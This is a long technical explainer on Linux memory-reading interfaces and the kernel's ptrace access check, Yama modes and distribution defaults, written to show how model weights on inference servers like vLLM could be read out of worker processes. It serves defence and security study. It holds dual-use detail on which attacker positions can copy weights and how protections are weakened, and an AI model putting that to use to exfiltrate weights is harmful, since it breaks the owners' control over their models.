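# Reading a running inference process's memory on Linux through ptrace, process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem

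## Processes, memory and permissions on an inference server

Linux has several interfaces that let one running program read another's memory. They exist mainly for debugging, because a debugger is a separate program that has to read a faulty program's memory while the faulty program runs. The best known is ptrace, short for "process trace". It is a system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

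On a machine that serves an AI model, a process's memory can hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's consent. The machine's operator therefore has to know which programs can read which memory, and that depends on how Linux separates programs.

### Processes and address spaces

A process is a running instance of a program, with its own memory. The kernel assigns each new process a number, the process ID (PID). A process may contain several threads, which run separately but share its memory.

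Every memory access by a program uses a virtual address, which the processor translates into a physical address, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*. Translation works in blocks called pages, typically 4 KiB each. The processor finds the right page through a hierarchy of page tables. The high bits of the virtual address select an entry in the top-level table, that entry leads to a table one level down, and so on until the last table gives the address of a physical page. The lowest bits give the position inside that page. A processor register holds the location of the top-level table.

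Address translation also keeps processes apart. The kernel maintains separate page tables for each process and changes the register that points to them when it switches between processes. The same virtual address in two processes therefore normally leads to different physical pages. A program can't reach another process's data by trying every address it has, because its own page tables don't map to that data and only the kernel can edit them. Two processes share memory only where the kernel has entered the same physical page in both sets of tables.

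A process's address space is the range of virtual addresses it can use. It is divided into mappings, contiguous stretches that each have one set of permissions and one source. Linux lists them in the file /proc/pid/maps, where "pid" stands for the process's number. The sample listing in the Linux manual page *proc_pid_maps(5)* begins with a mapping of 82 pages that the process may read and execute but not write. Its source is the file /usr/bin/dbus-daemon, so this is the program's own code. A few lines down is the heap, which holds data that the program creates as it runs. The process can read and write the heap, which is anonymous, the kernel developers' term for memory not backed by a file.

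A server may map the model file directly into its address space, or it may read the file and copy the weights into anonymous memory. In the second case, main memory can hold two copies of the weights for a while, because the kernel also keeps recently read file data in its page cache to avoid slow disk reads.

The kernel can access all of this memory. It will copy data from one process (the target) to the process requesting it (the caller) if the caller passes a permission check against the target. There are four usual ways to make this request.

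| Interface | What it does |
|---|---|
| ptrace | System call with which the caller controls the target's execution and reads or changes its memory and registers |
| process_vm_readv | System call that copies data directly from the target's address space into the caller's |
| /proc/pid/mem | File through which the caller opens and reads the target's memory pages |
| gcore | Command that writes a core file, a copy of the target's memory and registers, and leaves the target running |

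Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* lists breakpoint debugging and system call tracing as the main uses of ptrace. The process_vm_readv call was instead designed for fast message passing between cooperating processes, since it copies data once where a pipe would copy it twice, according to Linux man-pages' *process_vm_readv(2)*. The file /proc/pid/mem is the simplest of the four, and Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)* (2025) covers it in two sentences, one of them about permission. Unlike the other three, gcore is an ordinary program, and it comes from the project behind the GDB debugger. GNU's *gcore(1)* describes its output as equivalent to the file that the kernel produces when a process crashes.

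### Users, root and capabilities

Permission depends first on which user the caller runs as. The kernel identifies each user by a number, the user ID, and every process has several user IDs and group IDs. According to *credentials(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the real user ID determines who owns the process, while the effective user ID determines what the process may do with shared resources. The two are usually the same. A new process inherits its parent's IDs, so everything a service launches runs as the same user unless a program changes the ID.

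On a server, a user ID usually identifies an account that software runs under, not a person. An operator can run five unrelated services under one account. The kernel then treats all five as the same user, even if the operator thinks of them as separate.

User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator. On traditional Unix systems, a process with an effective user ID of 0 bypassed all the kernel's permission checks, and every other process was subject to them. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate capabilities, which Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists. For example, loading code into the kernel and setting the clock require different capabilities. A process with the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability can trace arbitrary processes with ptrace and read their memory through /proc/pid/mem or process_vm_readv.

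Linux divides root's privileges into capabilities so that an attacker who takes over a program with one capability gets less than an attacker who takes over root. This works for most capabilities, but it does little to protect model weights if the program has CAP_SYS_PTRACE, because a thief only needs to read other processes' memory to steal them. A process can have user ID 0 and still lack CAP_SYS_PTRACE, if whoever started it removed that capability.

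A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Some containers have their own user namespace, within which user IDs and capabilities have a separate meaning. Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* describes the typical case, in which a process has user ID 0 inside the namespace and an ordinary, unprivileged ID outside it. Such a process can hold every capability inside the namespace and none outside. Other containers share the host's user namespace, so their user 0 is the host's user 0. It is limited by the container software's removal of some capabilities and by the other barriers around the container.

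None of this protects a container from the host. A process with a capability in one user namespace also has it in every namespace nested below it, so root on the host, with its usual capabilities, can inspect processes in any container on the machine.

### How an inference server is laid out

An inference server is a program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Large models need several GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, and each GPU has its own memory. Usually, a front-end process accepts requests, and the server starts one worker process per GPU when it launches.

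vLLM, a widely used open-source server, follows this design with one more layer in the middle. In vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the front end is an API server process, which receives requests over HTTP, converts text into the numerical tokens that the model works on, and streams the results back. Behind it, an engine core process decides which requests to run and when. It passes the work to the GPU workers, and each worker loads model weights, runs the model's computations and manages the memory of its GPU. With four GPUs and the standard settings, one launch command produces six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. Larger arrangements multiply quickly. Eight GPUs that serve four copies of a model, two GPUs to a copy, come to 17 processes, though still only eight of them are workers.

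The API server handles network requests, while a separate process loads the weights. The API server exchanges messages with the engine core over sockets and does not need the model in its own address space.

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), stored at 2 bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. Two bytes per parameter is a common choice, and vLLM's example of a model with 405 billion parameters and roughly 810 GB of weights has the same ratio. On a server with four GPUs, the 140 GB divide into four shards of about 35 GB, one for each worker. vLLM splits the weights as it loads them, so each worker creates only the part of each layer that it needs, without first building the whole model. Anyone who wanted all 140 GB from the workers would have to read all four. One shard fills about 8.5 million 4 KiB pages, but the amount in the computer's main memory at a given moment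 may differ, because the GPU computes with weights held in its own memory.

All six processes normally run as the same user because they come from one command and inherit its IDs. In the official container image for NVIDIA GPUs, that user is root (user ID 0) by default. vLLM's *Using Docker* gives "backward compatibility" as the reason. An operator can instead select the image's unprivileged account (user ID 2000) at launch, or build an image that uses this account by default. The documented launch command for AMD GPUs also adds CAP_SYS_PTRACE to the container.

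The processes share some memory in normal operation. vLLM relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that passes data between processes through shared memory, and the documented launch commands give the container access to the host's shared memory for this purpose. This sharing is limited to particular pages and does not give one worker access to another's whole address space.

### Why encrypted files do not help

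Many operators encrypt model files on disk and in transit, which helps protect them if someone steals a drive or taps a connection. This encryption doesn't protect the memory of a running inference process. A GPU cannot do ordinary matrix arithmetic on ciphertext, so the server has to decrypt the weights before it can answer its first request. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the decryption of data and models in system memory as a "critical exposure window". According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a running program's data is in plaintext, and the host's operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it. A caller that reads the process's memory gets the same decrypted bytes that the process itself would read.

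Confidential computing aims to close this gap with hardware that shields a running workload from the machine's own operating system. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for applying it to inference to protect the model, user data (prompts and answers), or both. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the inference server runs inside a protected virtual machine, and the model files stay encrypted until a separate service has verified the virtual machine and released the key. The host can then run the server without being able to read the model.

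However, the protection surrounds the virtual machine as a whole. NVIDIA's design requires every component with access to plaintext weights to be inside the boundary, where a Linux kernel manages processes as usual. One process in the virtual machine can still request access to another's memory from that kernel.

### The two readers

Two kinds of caller have a realistic chance of a yes from the kernel.

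The same-user reader is a process that has the same user ID as the worker and no special capabilities. It might be another service under the same account, a maintenance script, or an engineer's terminal session. The most worrying candidate is the server's own front end, the API server, because it constantly parses input from strangers. An attacker who takes it over through a flaw in that code controls a process that doesn't hold the weights but has the same user ID as the workers that do.

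The root reader is a process with root's powers over the target, which here means it holds CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace. The host's administrator normally has this capability. A monitoring program may have been granted it, and an intruder can gain it by escalating from an ordinary account to root.

A process with user ID 0 is not necessarily a root reader. In vLLM's default container for NVIDIA GPUs, the API server and the workers all have user ID 0, so a hijacked API server is at least a same-user reader. It is a root reader only if the container has CAP_SYS_PTRACE. A process with a different user ID and no capabilities is neither, and the kernel denies it access unless the permission check has a flaw.

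An attacker who already runs code inside a worker needs none of the four interfaces. The code runs with the worker's page tables, so it can read weights in the worker's address space with the same ordinary instructions the worker uses, without a permission check by the kernel. It can also use the worker's access to its GPU. Even if the code did use an interface that involves the permission check, it would pass, because access within a single process is always allowed, according to Linux man-pages. A malicious software package that the worker loads at start-up would be in this position, however strictly the operator had limited ptrace and the other interfaces. Those limits help against an attacker who has reached the machine, or even the server's front end, but has not yet got into a worker.

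## How the kernel decides whether one process may read another

A caller outside the worker has to pass the ptrace access check, the kernel's test of whether one process may inspect another. The check applies to process_vm_readv and many of the files under /proc as well as to ptrace. According to Linux man-pages, the result depends on the two processes' user IDs, group IDs and capabilities, on whether the target is "dumpable" (roughly, whether the kernel may write its memory to a core file), and on any Linux Security Modules. A Linux Security Module (LSM) is a kernel component that can refuse an action the ordinary permission rules allow.

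A caller that fails the check usually gets an error, but in a few cases it gets a harmless substitute. For example, /proc/pid/wchan normally names the kernel function in which a process is waiting. *linux/fs/proc/base.c*, the kernel source file behind much of /proc, prints a 0 there for callers that fail the check.

Each interface runs the check with two settings. The access level, read or attach, reflects how dangerous the access is. The other setting determines which of the caller's credentials (its IDs and capabilities) the kernel uses.

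### Read level and attach level

Until version 2.6.27, Linux had only one level of access check. It now has two, read and attach. The read level covers operations that the kernel developers consider less dangerous, such as reading /proc/pid/environ, which holds a process's initial environment variables, or calling kcmp, which reports whether two processes share a kernel resource like an open file. The attach level covers operations that change or control the target, such as attaching to it with ptrace or writing to its memory with process_vm_writev.

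The kernel requires the attach level to read a process's memory through either /proc/pid/mem or process_vm_readv, even though reading changes nothing in the target. The file /proc/pid/mem requires it because a process can also write to the file. The process_vm_readv call can only read, and kernel developer Andrii Nakryiko remarked in the Linux kernel's *mm,procfs* (2025) that the read level "seems more reasonable" for it.

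A change to another system call, process_madvise, shows how powerful the developers consider attach-level permission. The call lets one process advise the kernel on how to manage another's memory, for instance which pages to move out of main memory. It originally required attach-level permission, which lets a caller take complete control of the target, far more than a memory-management tool needs. According to *process_madvise(2)*, since Linux 5.12 the call has instead required read-level permission and CAP_SYS_NICE, a capability that covers process priorities.

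The manual's algorithm applies the same tests of IDs, dumpability and capabilities at the read and attach levels, so for many callers the level makes no difference. It does make a difference under some security modules, including Yama, which restricts only attach-level operations and has its own section below, and for holders of CAP_PERFMON, a capability for performance monitoring. On a machine with no such module and no process holding CAP_PERFMON, a process that can read a worker's environment variables can also read the worker's memory.

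### Filesystem and real credentials

Besides its real and effective user IDs, each process has a filesystem user ID, which Linux uses for file access and which almost always equals the effective one. Each process also has a permitted set of capabilities it may use and an effective set of those it has switched on.

Since Linux 4.5, every use of the check has had to specify one of two combinations:

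- **Filesystem credentials** are the caller's filesystem user and group IDs and its effective capabilities.
- **Real credentials** are its real user and group IDs and its permitted capabilities. The manual gives only "historical reasons" for using the real IDs, since most kernel interfaces look at the effective ones.

The developers introduced the distinction to fix a security problem described in the Linux kernel's *ptrace* commit (a recorded change to the source code). A service running as root sometimes drops its privileges temporarily while acting for an ordinary user, so that the kernel will refuse anything the user could not do. It can do this by setting its effective user ID to the user's while keeping a real user ID of 0. The old check used the real ID and the permitted capabilities, which were still root's, so the service could get information from /proc that the user had no right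 to see.

| Interface | Level | Caller's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| process_vm_readv | Attach | Real |
| /proc/pid/mem | Attach | Filesystem |
| /proc/pid/maps and /proc/pid/environ | Read | Filesystem |
| process_madvise | Read, plus CAP_SYS_NICE | Filesystem |

The two memory-reading interfaces can therefore produce different results for the same caller. A root service that has lowered only its effective user ID could fail the check for /proc/pid/mem but pass the one for process_vm_readv on the same target. This is rare, because ordinary processes and typical root processes have the same user ID in every role.

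### The check in order

The kernel first checks whether the caller and the target are threads of the same process. If they are, it allows access without further checks. The memory-reading interfaces also skip the access check in the unusual case where two separate processes share an address space, since the caller can already read everything in it.

Otherwise, the kernel compares the caller's filesystem or real user and group IDs, depending on the interface, with the target's. The caller's user ID must equal the target's real, effective and saved-set user IDs, and its group ID must equal the target's three corresponding group IDs. (The saved-set ID is one that a process can switch back to later.) If any of the six differs, the kernel denies access unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace. For example, a maintenance script that runs under the worker's account but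 with a different group ID fails this comparison.

Comparing all three user IDs protects programs such as passwd, which needs root's powers to change a user's password. When user 2000 starts passwd, the new process has a real user ID of 2000, but its effective and saved-set IDs are 0. If the kernel compared only real IDs, user 2000 could read that process's memory.

The kernel next checks the target's dumpable value. Most processes have a value of 1 and pass. If the target has any other value, the kernel denies access even to a caller with the right IDs, unless that caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

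Finally, the kernel consults its security modules. One of them, commoncap, is always active and implements the rules for capabilities. It lets the caller through in either of two cases:

- The caller and the target are in the same user namespace, and the caller has every capability in the target's permitted set.
- The caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace.

In the first case, commoncap checks the caller's effective capabilities if the interface uses filesystem credentials, and the caller's permitted capabilities if it uses real credentials.

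Commoncap compares capabilities so that a process can't use another process to gain capabilities it lacks. Suppose two processes run as the same user, but only the first may load code into the kernel. If the second could attach to the first with ptrace, it could make the first load any code into the kernel.

This comparison rarely blocks a read on an inference server, because one command starts the API server and the workers, and they normally have the same capabilities. If an operator gave the workers a capability that the API server lacked, the API server would fail the comparison and could no longer read their memory. That would be a side effect of the rule, and giving the API server the same capability would remove it.

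Even if a caller passes the commoncap check, any other enabled security module, such as Yama or SELinux, can deny access. If none does, the kernel allows it.

### What makes a process non-dumpable

*ptrace* (Torvalds, 2026) describes dumpability as a property of a process's memory that comes from whether the process can produce a core file. A value of 0 means no core file, 1 is the normal setting, and 2 allows a core file that only root can read. It makes sense for the access check to use the same attribute, because a core file and a direct read expose the same bytes.

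A program can make itself non-dumpable with the PR_SET_DUMPABLE option of prctl, a system call for changing a process's own settings. Programs that hold passwords or cryptographic keys sometimes do this. An inference server could too, and the section on restricting the interfaces covers how much that would help.

The kernel also changes the dumpable attribute when a process's user IDs, group IDs or capabilities change (Kim, 2026, *ptrace*). Suppose a service starts as root, reads a secret key and then switches to user 2000. All its IDs now match those of user 2000's other processes, but the key is still in its memory. The dumpable test stops those processes from reading it.

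This protection ends when the process starts a new program, because the kernel then replaces the address space and sets the dumpable attribute again. Container software usually starts as root, switches to the account that the operator chose, and then runs the server. Because the switch happens before the server starts, the kernel normally gives the server a dumpable value of 1, so running workers under an unprivileged account does not make them non-dumpable.

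The third cause is a program file that the user may run but not read. The kernel makes a process running such a file non-dumpable, because the user could otherwise recover the program from the process's memory. This does not protect a typical inference server written in Python, because its program file is the Python interpreter, which anyone on the machine can normally read.

Users used to be able to get around the rule about unreadable files by running the program and having it enter a new user namespace where they held CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which overrode the dumpable test. The Linux kernel's *mm* commit closed this loophole by recording a user namespace when the program starts. To override the dumpable test, the caller now needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE in that recorded namespace, so moving the process to another namespace later doesn't bypass the test.

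According to *History log of /linux/kernel/exec_state.c* (Brauner, 2026), a child process gets its own copy of its parent's dumpable value, while threads that share an address space share one value. A process gets a new value when it executes a new program. If a server's main process makes itself non-dumpable and then creates workers as copies of itself, the workers are non-dumpable too. If it creates each worker by running the Python interpreter again, the workers normally start out dumpable, and each has to make the prctl call itself to become non-dumpable.

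Brauner's changes were part of a repair to the check. Torvalds noted in May 2026 that the kernel also uses dumpability to control access to things other than memory, even for threads that no longer have any memory. Until then the kernel had stored dumpability with the address space, which a thread gives up before it has fully exited. This is the background to CVE-2026-46333, which the section on kernel flaws covers. Brauner moved the dumpable value and the recorded user namespace into a separate structure that stays with the thread until it has fully exited, and submitted the work for Linux 7.2. The rules for what makes a process non-dumpable did not change.

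### Where CAP_SYS_PTRACE counts

CAP_SYS_PTRACE overrides the ID comparison, the dumpable test and commoncap's comparison of capabilities. A caller that holds it over the target may read the target's memory unless another security module denies access. Operators have reason to grant it sparingly. Nakryiko (2025) proposed a narrower alternative for profilers in *mm,procfs*, where the main objection to CAP_SYS_PTRACE was that its holder can fully control arbitrary processes.

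However, the capability only works if the caller holds it in the target's user namespace. Root in a container with its own user namespace can use it on the container's processes, but not on a worker that runs directly on the host. The kernel's *userns* commit, which extended ptrace to user namespaces, explains that comparing two processes' capabilities is only meaningful when both are in the same namespace.

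If the container shares the host's user namespace, CAP_SYS_PTRACE inside it is the same capability that the host's root has. The kernel's check would then let the container's root, with that capability, read any process on the machine. The main remaining barrier is that a caller has to name its target by PID, and a container normally can't see the PIDs of processes outside it. Operators sometimes remove that barrier so that a monitoring container can see the whole machine.

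According to Linux man-pages, a process in the parent user namespace has all capabilities in a child namespace if its effective user ID matches that of the child's creator. If an engineer uses an ordinary account to start an inference server in a container with its own user namespace, the engineer's other processes on the host have CAP_SYS_PTRACE over the server, even though they have no capabilities on the host. A compromised development tool running under the same account could read the server's memory, and making the workers non-dumpable would not necessarily stop it.

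### One worker and four callers

Suppose a worker runs directly on the host with user ID 2000 and group ID 2000. It has no capabilities, its dumpable value is 1, and the machine uses neither Yama nor any other module that restricts these reads. Four processes that can see the worker's PID try to read its memory. Within each process, the real, effective, saved and filesystem user IDs are the same, so process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem give the same result. The last of the four is root in a container that shares the host's user namespace.

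| Caller | Same process? | ID comparison | Dumpable test | Commoncap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same user (ID 2000, no capabilities) | No | All six IDs match | Passes, value is 1 | Passes, neither process has capabilities | Allowed |
| Another user (ID 3000, no capabilities) | No | No match and no CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Not reached | Not reached | Denied |
| Root on the host (ID 0, all capabilities) | No | No match, but has CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
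| Root in a container (ID 0, no CAP_SYS_PTRACE) | No | No match and no CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Not reached | Not reached | Denied |

If the worker were non-dumpable, the same-user caller would fail the dumpable test. Root on the host would still get through.

Whether root in the container can read a worker's memory depends on the worker's user ID. In vLLM's default container for NVIDIA GPUs, a hijacked API server is like the fourth caller, root without CAP_SYS_PTRACE. The workers also run as user 0, are dumpable, and have the same capabilities as the API server, so the kernel allows the read. Leaving CAP_SYS_PTRACE out of the container does not stop a process from reading another that runs as the same user.

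Suppose the same API server could see a root process on the host. The IDs match again, since both processes have user ID 0 in the same user namespace, and the host process is dumpable. Only commoncap's comparison of capabilities stops the read, because the host process has capabilities that the server lacks.

Root in a container may also be able to avoid the denial in the table's last row. It often keeps CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID, which let a process change its user and group IDs, so it could become user 2000 and count as a same-user caller. An operator who relies on this denial has to remove those capabilities as well.

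### CAP_PERFMON and the read-only files

In January 2025, Nakryiko proposed letting holders of CAP_PERFMON read /proc/pid/maps and similar files of other processes. Profilers, which measure where programs spend their time, need the list of mappings to tell which library a memory address belongs to. Until then, they needed CAP_SYS_PTRACE to read the list for other users' processes. Nakryiko wrote that large production environments discourage granting that capability, even to system-wide profilers. CAP_PERFMON already gave access to similar information through the kernel's performance-monitoring interface, so the change revealed little new information.

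The kernel developers accepted the proposal for Linux 6.15. Morton (2025) included it in *non-MM updates for 6.15-rc1*, a batch of changes sent to Torvalds on March 30, 2025. Older kernels don't have it unless their distributor has added it.

The kernel allows a caller to access another process's address space if the two already share it or, failing that, if the caller passes the ptrace access check. The new code also allows access when the request is at the read level and the caller has CAP_PERFMON. This addition does not apply to /proc/pid/mem or process_vm_readv, because both require attach-level access.

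The new test comes after the ptrace access check and does not depend on its result, so CAP_PERFMON works even if the target is non-dumpable. An inference server's list of mappings reveals where its memory is and, if the server maps the model file directly, the file's path, but it doesn't reveal any weights. The environment variables in /proc/pid/environ may be the bigger concern, since operators often use them to pass access tokens to a service.

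The documentation that came with the change does not fully match the code. In *docs,procfs*, Nakryiko (2025) describes /proc/pid/mem as the only exception to the new permission and as requiring CAP_SYS_PTRACE. But a same-user caller can open /proc/pid/mem without any capability, as the example above shows. The links in /proc/pid/fd, which show the files a process has open, are also exceptions because the kernel applies the ptrace access check to them directly, so CAP_PERFMON does not grant access.

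CAP_PERFMON also carries risks. Horn (2025), in *uprobes are destructive but exposed by perf under CAP_PERFMON*, understands it as permission to read data such as other processes' registers and stack memory, but not to interfere with how they run. The stack holds the working data of a program's current function calls, so a server's weights would not normally be there. However, Horn points out that a holder of CAP_PERFMON could also place probes in another process's code, and that a badly placed probe could corrupt it.

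Since 2025, lowering the attach-level requirement for process_vm_readv to the read level, with no other change, would let any profiler with CAP_PERFMON copy a worker's entire address space, including any weights in it. Nakryiko considered lowering it reasonable. The condition was still in the code in mid-2026, when Nesterov proposed in *mm_access* to reorganize the surrounding function, then dropped the idea after other developers objected.

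## Yama's ptrace_scope and other security modules

A process can normally read the memory of a worker running as the same user, unless a security module denies the read. Kernel developer Kees Cook wrote the Yama module to restrict this kind of access. Its main setting, ptrace_scope, has been part of Linux since version 3.4 and limits which callers pass attach-level checks.

Yama restricts ptrace because a user's processes could otherwise all inspect one another. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* gives the example of an attacker who takes over the chat program Pidgin. The attacker could attach to the same user's browser, remote login sessions or key-holding agent and copy credentials from their memory without tricking the user. Attacks that hijacked login sessions this way already existed when Cook wrote the module. Services that share an account on an inference server are exposed to each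 other in the same way.

Some programs, including ssh-agent, which holds login keys, already protected themselves by becoming non-dumpable, but many did not. Yama covers every process on the machine, including those whose developers hadn't considered the problem. Cook based the original rule, which let a process trace only its own children, on grsecurity, a set of kernel security patches.

### The four modes

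The setting is a number from 0 to 3 in /proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope. Each running kernel has one value. Containers share the host's kernel, so a container built from an Ubuntu image uses the host's setting rather than Ubuntu's default.

| Mode | Name | Callers that Yama lets through at the attach level | Can a parent trace a child that requests it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classic | All | Yes |
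| 1 | Restricted | Ancestors of the target, debuggers the target has declared, and holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Yes |
| 2 | Admin-only | Holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Only if the parent has CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 3 | No attach | None | No |

The tracer must hold the capability in the target's user namespace. The last column covers PTRACE_TRACEME, a request that a new process makes to have its parent trace it. Debuggers use it when they start a program. In mode 1, an engineer can therefore still launch a program under a debugger, but needs root to attach the debugger to an unrelated process that is already running.

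Yama can only take permission away, so a parent without capabilities still can't read a child that runs as a different user, even in mode 0.

The ptrace_scope modes also affect process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem, although the kernel documentation describes the modes in terms of attaching with ptrace. Cook's *yama_lsm.c*, the module's source code, applies the test to every attach-level request, and both interfaces make one.

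To apply the descendant rule, Yama starts at the target and follows the links from child to parent until it reaches the caller or the top of the process tree. A grandparent therefore passes the check, as a parent does. The rule doesn't let a child read its parent or siblings read each other. Yama checks the tree as it is at that moment. If a process in the middle of the chain exits, the kernel gives its children a new parent, and a process above it may no longer count as their ancestor.

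Yama logs refused attempts in the kernel log with the command line and PID of both processes, but it rate-limits these messages. A message with a GPU worker as the target is worth an operator's attention. The absence of messages is only weak evidence that nobody has read a worker's memory, because Yama logs nothing when it allows access.

### Declared debuggers

Mode 1 on its own would break many crash handlers. These are often separate processes that inspect a program after it fails, and they are not necessarily its ancestors. A program can exempt its handler by passing the handler's PID to the prctl system call with the PR_SET_PTRACER option. The handler and its descendants then pass Yama's test for that program. The crash handlers of KDE, Chromium and Firefox work this way, and Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, uses the option to let its own processes trace one another.

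A process can have only one declared debugger at a time. Declaring another replaces the first, and the process can withdraw the exception by giving a PID of 0. A child does not inherit its parent's exception, because Cook's code does not copy the record when a process creates a child. Yama also makes an exception for a process that is already tracing the target, so that a debugger can use process_vm_readv after attaching.

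Under mode 1, the special value PR_SET_PTRACER_ANY opens the target to any caller that passes the rest of the access check, as if that one process were in mode 0. Only the target can request this exception, but any code inside it can do so, including a library that a worker loads for some other purpose. The request doesn't change the value of ptrace_scope, which stays at 1. Modes 2 and 3 ignore declared debuggers.

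### Mode 1 on an inference server

Suppose an API server starts an engine core, which starts four GPU workers. All six processes are dumpable, have the same user and group IDs, and have no capabilities. The table shows who can read the memory of one worker if no other security module restricts the read and no process has declared a debugger.

| Caller | Relation to the worker | Mode 0 | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
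|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Grandparent | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Engine core | Parent | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Another worker | Sibling | Allowed | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Unrelated service under the same account | None | Allowed | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Root on the host, with CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Any | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |

Mode 1 stops an unrelated service or a stray maintenance script from reading the workers' memory, but it does not stop the API server, the process most exposed to attack. An attacker who takes over the API server can still read the memory of all four workers because they are descendants of that process.

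The rule works better for the desktop programs that Cook had in mind. A user starts Pidgin and the browser separately, so neither is an ancestor of the other. On this inference server, the exposed program launched the programs that hold the secret.

Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) describes exploits that use the same gap. The attacker starts a privileged program, then uses a kernel flaw to take open files from it. Mode 1 did not block these exploits because the attacker's process was the program's parent.

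Whether mode 1 blocks a read depends on how the server arranges its processes. If a small launcher starts the API server and the engine core side by side, the API server is not an ancestor of the workers, so mode 1 stops it from reading their memory. The launcher could still read it, but the launcher does not parse requests from the network. If an engineer starts the server from a terminal, the shell in that terminal is also an ancestor of the workers and passes the mode 1 check as long as it remains one. An operator can check these relationships by listing the process tree on a running machine.

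### What the modes leave open

Yama applies only to attach-level checks, so even in mode 3, an unrelated service under the worker's account can read the worker's /proc/pid/maps and /proc/pid/environ. If the environment variables include an access token for the storage that holds the model files, a thief might be able to download the model without reading any weights from memory.

User namespaces further weaken modes 1 and 2. According to the Linux man-pages, creating a new user namespace "effectively removes the protection offered by Yama". The creator's processes in the parent namespace have CAP_SYS_PTRACE over processes in the new namespace, and both modes allow access by processes that have that capability.

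If an engineer starts the inference server in a container with its own user namespace, modes 1 and 2 don't protect it from the engineer's other processes on the host. The same is true if a program creates a user namespace to sandbox itself. The sandbox may limit what the program can do to other processes, but it makes the program easier for its user's other processes to read. Mode 3 has no exemption for capabilities, so namespaces don't weaken it.

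Creating a user namespace does not by itself give a caller access to an existing worker, because Yama checks whether the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace. Operators should consider which namespace the server runs in and which account created that namespace.

Ubuntu has reduced this problem somewhat. Version 23.10 added the option to use AppArmor, another security module, to stop unprivileged programs from using user namespaces, and version 24.04 turned this restriction on by default. An AppArmor profile can still allow programs that need user namespaces to use them, so an inference server in an approved container tool may still be less protected.

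### Whether an administrator can lower the setting

Qualys recommended mode 2 as a temporary defence against the flaw and wrote that ptrace_scope, once raised, could not be lowered without a reboot. CIQ's *Mitigating CVE-2026-46333 (ptrace Dumpability Exploit) on Rocky Linux* repeats the claim and includes a reboot in its instructions for undoing the change. The claim is true only of mode 3; an administrator can lower the setting from mode 1 or 2 without rebooting.

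Yama's source code shows that only mode 3 is locked. When a process writes a new value to `ptrace_scope`, Yama checks the current value. If it is 3, Yama raises the minimum accepted value to 3, so no other value is valid. Otherwise the minimum remains 0, and a process with the required privileges can move freely between modes. The change that introduced modes 2 and 3 was consistent with this, since Cook mentioned a lock only for mode 3 in *Yama*.

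The kernel documentation, SUSE and Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-004 Process Exit Race Condition* (2026) also describe only mode 3 as unchangeable once set. A commenter on the Qualys post reported that on Ubuntu 24.04 they could change the mode from 2 back to 1 but could not change it from 3.

Red Hat's procedure for leaving mode 2 is to delete the settings file that raised `ptrace_scope` and reload the remaining files. The reload lowers the value only if one of those files sets a lower one. Otherwise, the administrator has to write the lower value directly.

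An operator who believed Qualys might take a GPU server out of service for an unnecessary reboot. An intruder with full root powers can undo mode 2, and assuming otherwise would be a more serious mistake. Changing the setting requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE on the host, and anyone with that capability already passes mode 2's check.

### Defaults on common server distributions

The kernel's own default is 1, but distributions can change it, and several do.

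Ubuntu has restricted tracing to descendant processes since version 10.10, before Yama was part of the standard kernel. Its feature table lists the restriction for every release from 22.04 to 26.04. According to comments in a copy of Ubuntu's settings file hosted by OpenDev, ptrace_scope defaults to 1 because the average Ubuntu system does not need ptrace.

Debian sets ptrace_scope to 0 by default. Its developers enabled Yama after a request in 2013, then turned the restriction off by default because it interfered with debugging. In Debian's *Bug#1025071* (2025), user Niklas Sombert argued that almost nobody would turn it on, because they would not know it existed. Salvatore Bonaccorso of the kernel team called the arguments good and reopened the question, but it was too late to change the default for Debian 13. One remaining obstacle was that standard GDB still lacked a patch that Ubuntu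 applies. Debian's *Drop "yama: Disable by default"* proposes returning to the kernel's default of 1. The source code for Debian's later 6.17.7 kernel still sets 0.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and related distributions also relax the setting. CIQ gives 0 as the normal value on Rocky Linux, a rebuild of RHEL, so an operator should expect 0 on RHEL unless someone has changed it. The settings file in CentOS, also closely related to RHEL, advises against a higher value in normal use because it would break programs that rely on the ordinary ptrace rules, and suggests raising it only where there is no other way to keep processes apart.

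Fedora, from which Red Hat develops RHEL, has begun to move away from a ptrace_scope of 0. Every installation up to Fedora 44 had this value. According to Merey (2026), in *elfutils*, this was because the system's service manager needed a debugging library, which required a package containing only the line that set the value. Fedora's *Restrict ptrace by default* (2026) removes this dependency in Fedora 45, so the kernel's default of 1 applies until someone installs a debugging tool such as GDB or strace, which normally brings in the package that sets the value to 0.

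Fedora's engineering committee approved this compromise in March 2026, with five votes for, one against and one abstention. In the discussion under alking's ticket, *Change*, one critic objected that a single user who installed GDB would lower the protection for everyone on the machine. On a GPU server, an engineer who installs a debugger to investigate one crash could easily leave every worker's memory readable by other services running under the same account, long after the investigation ends.

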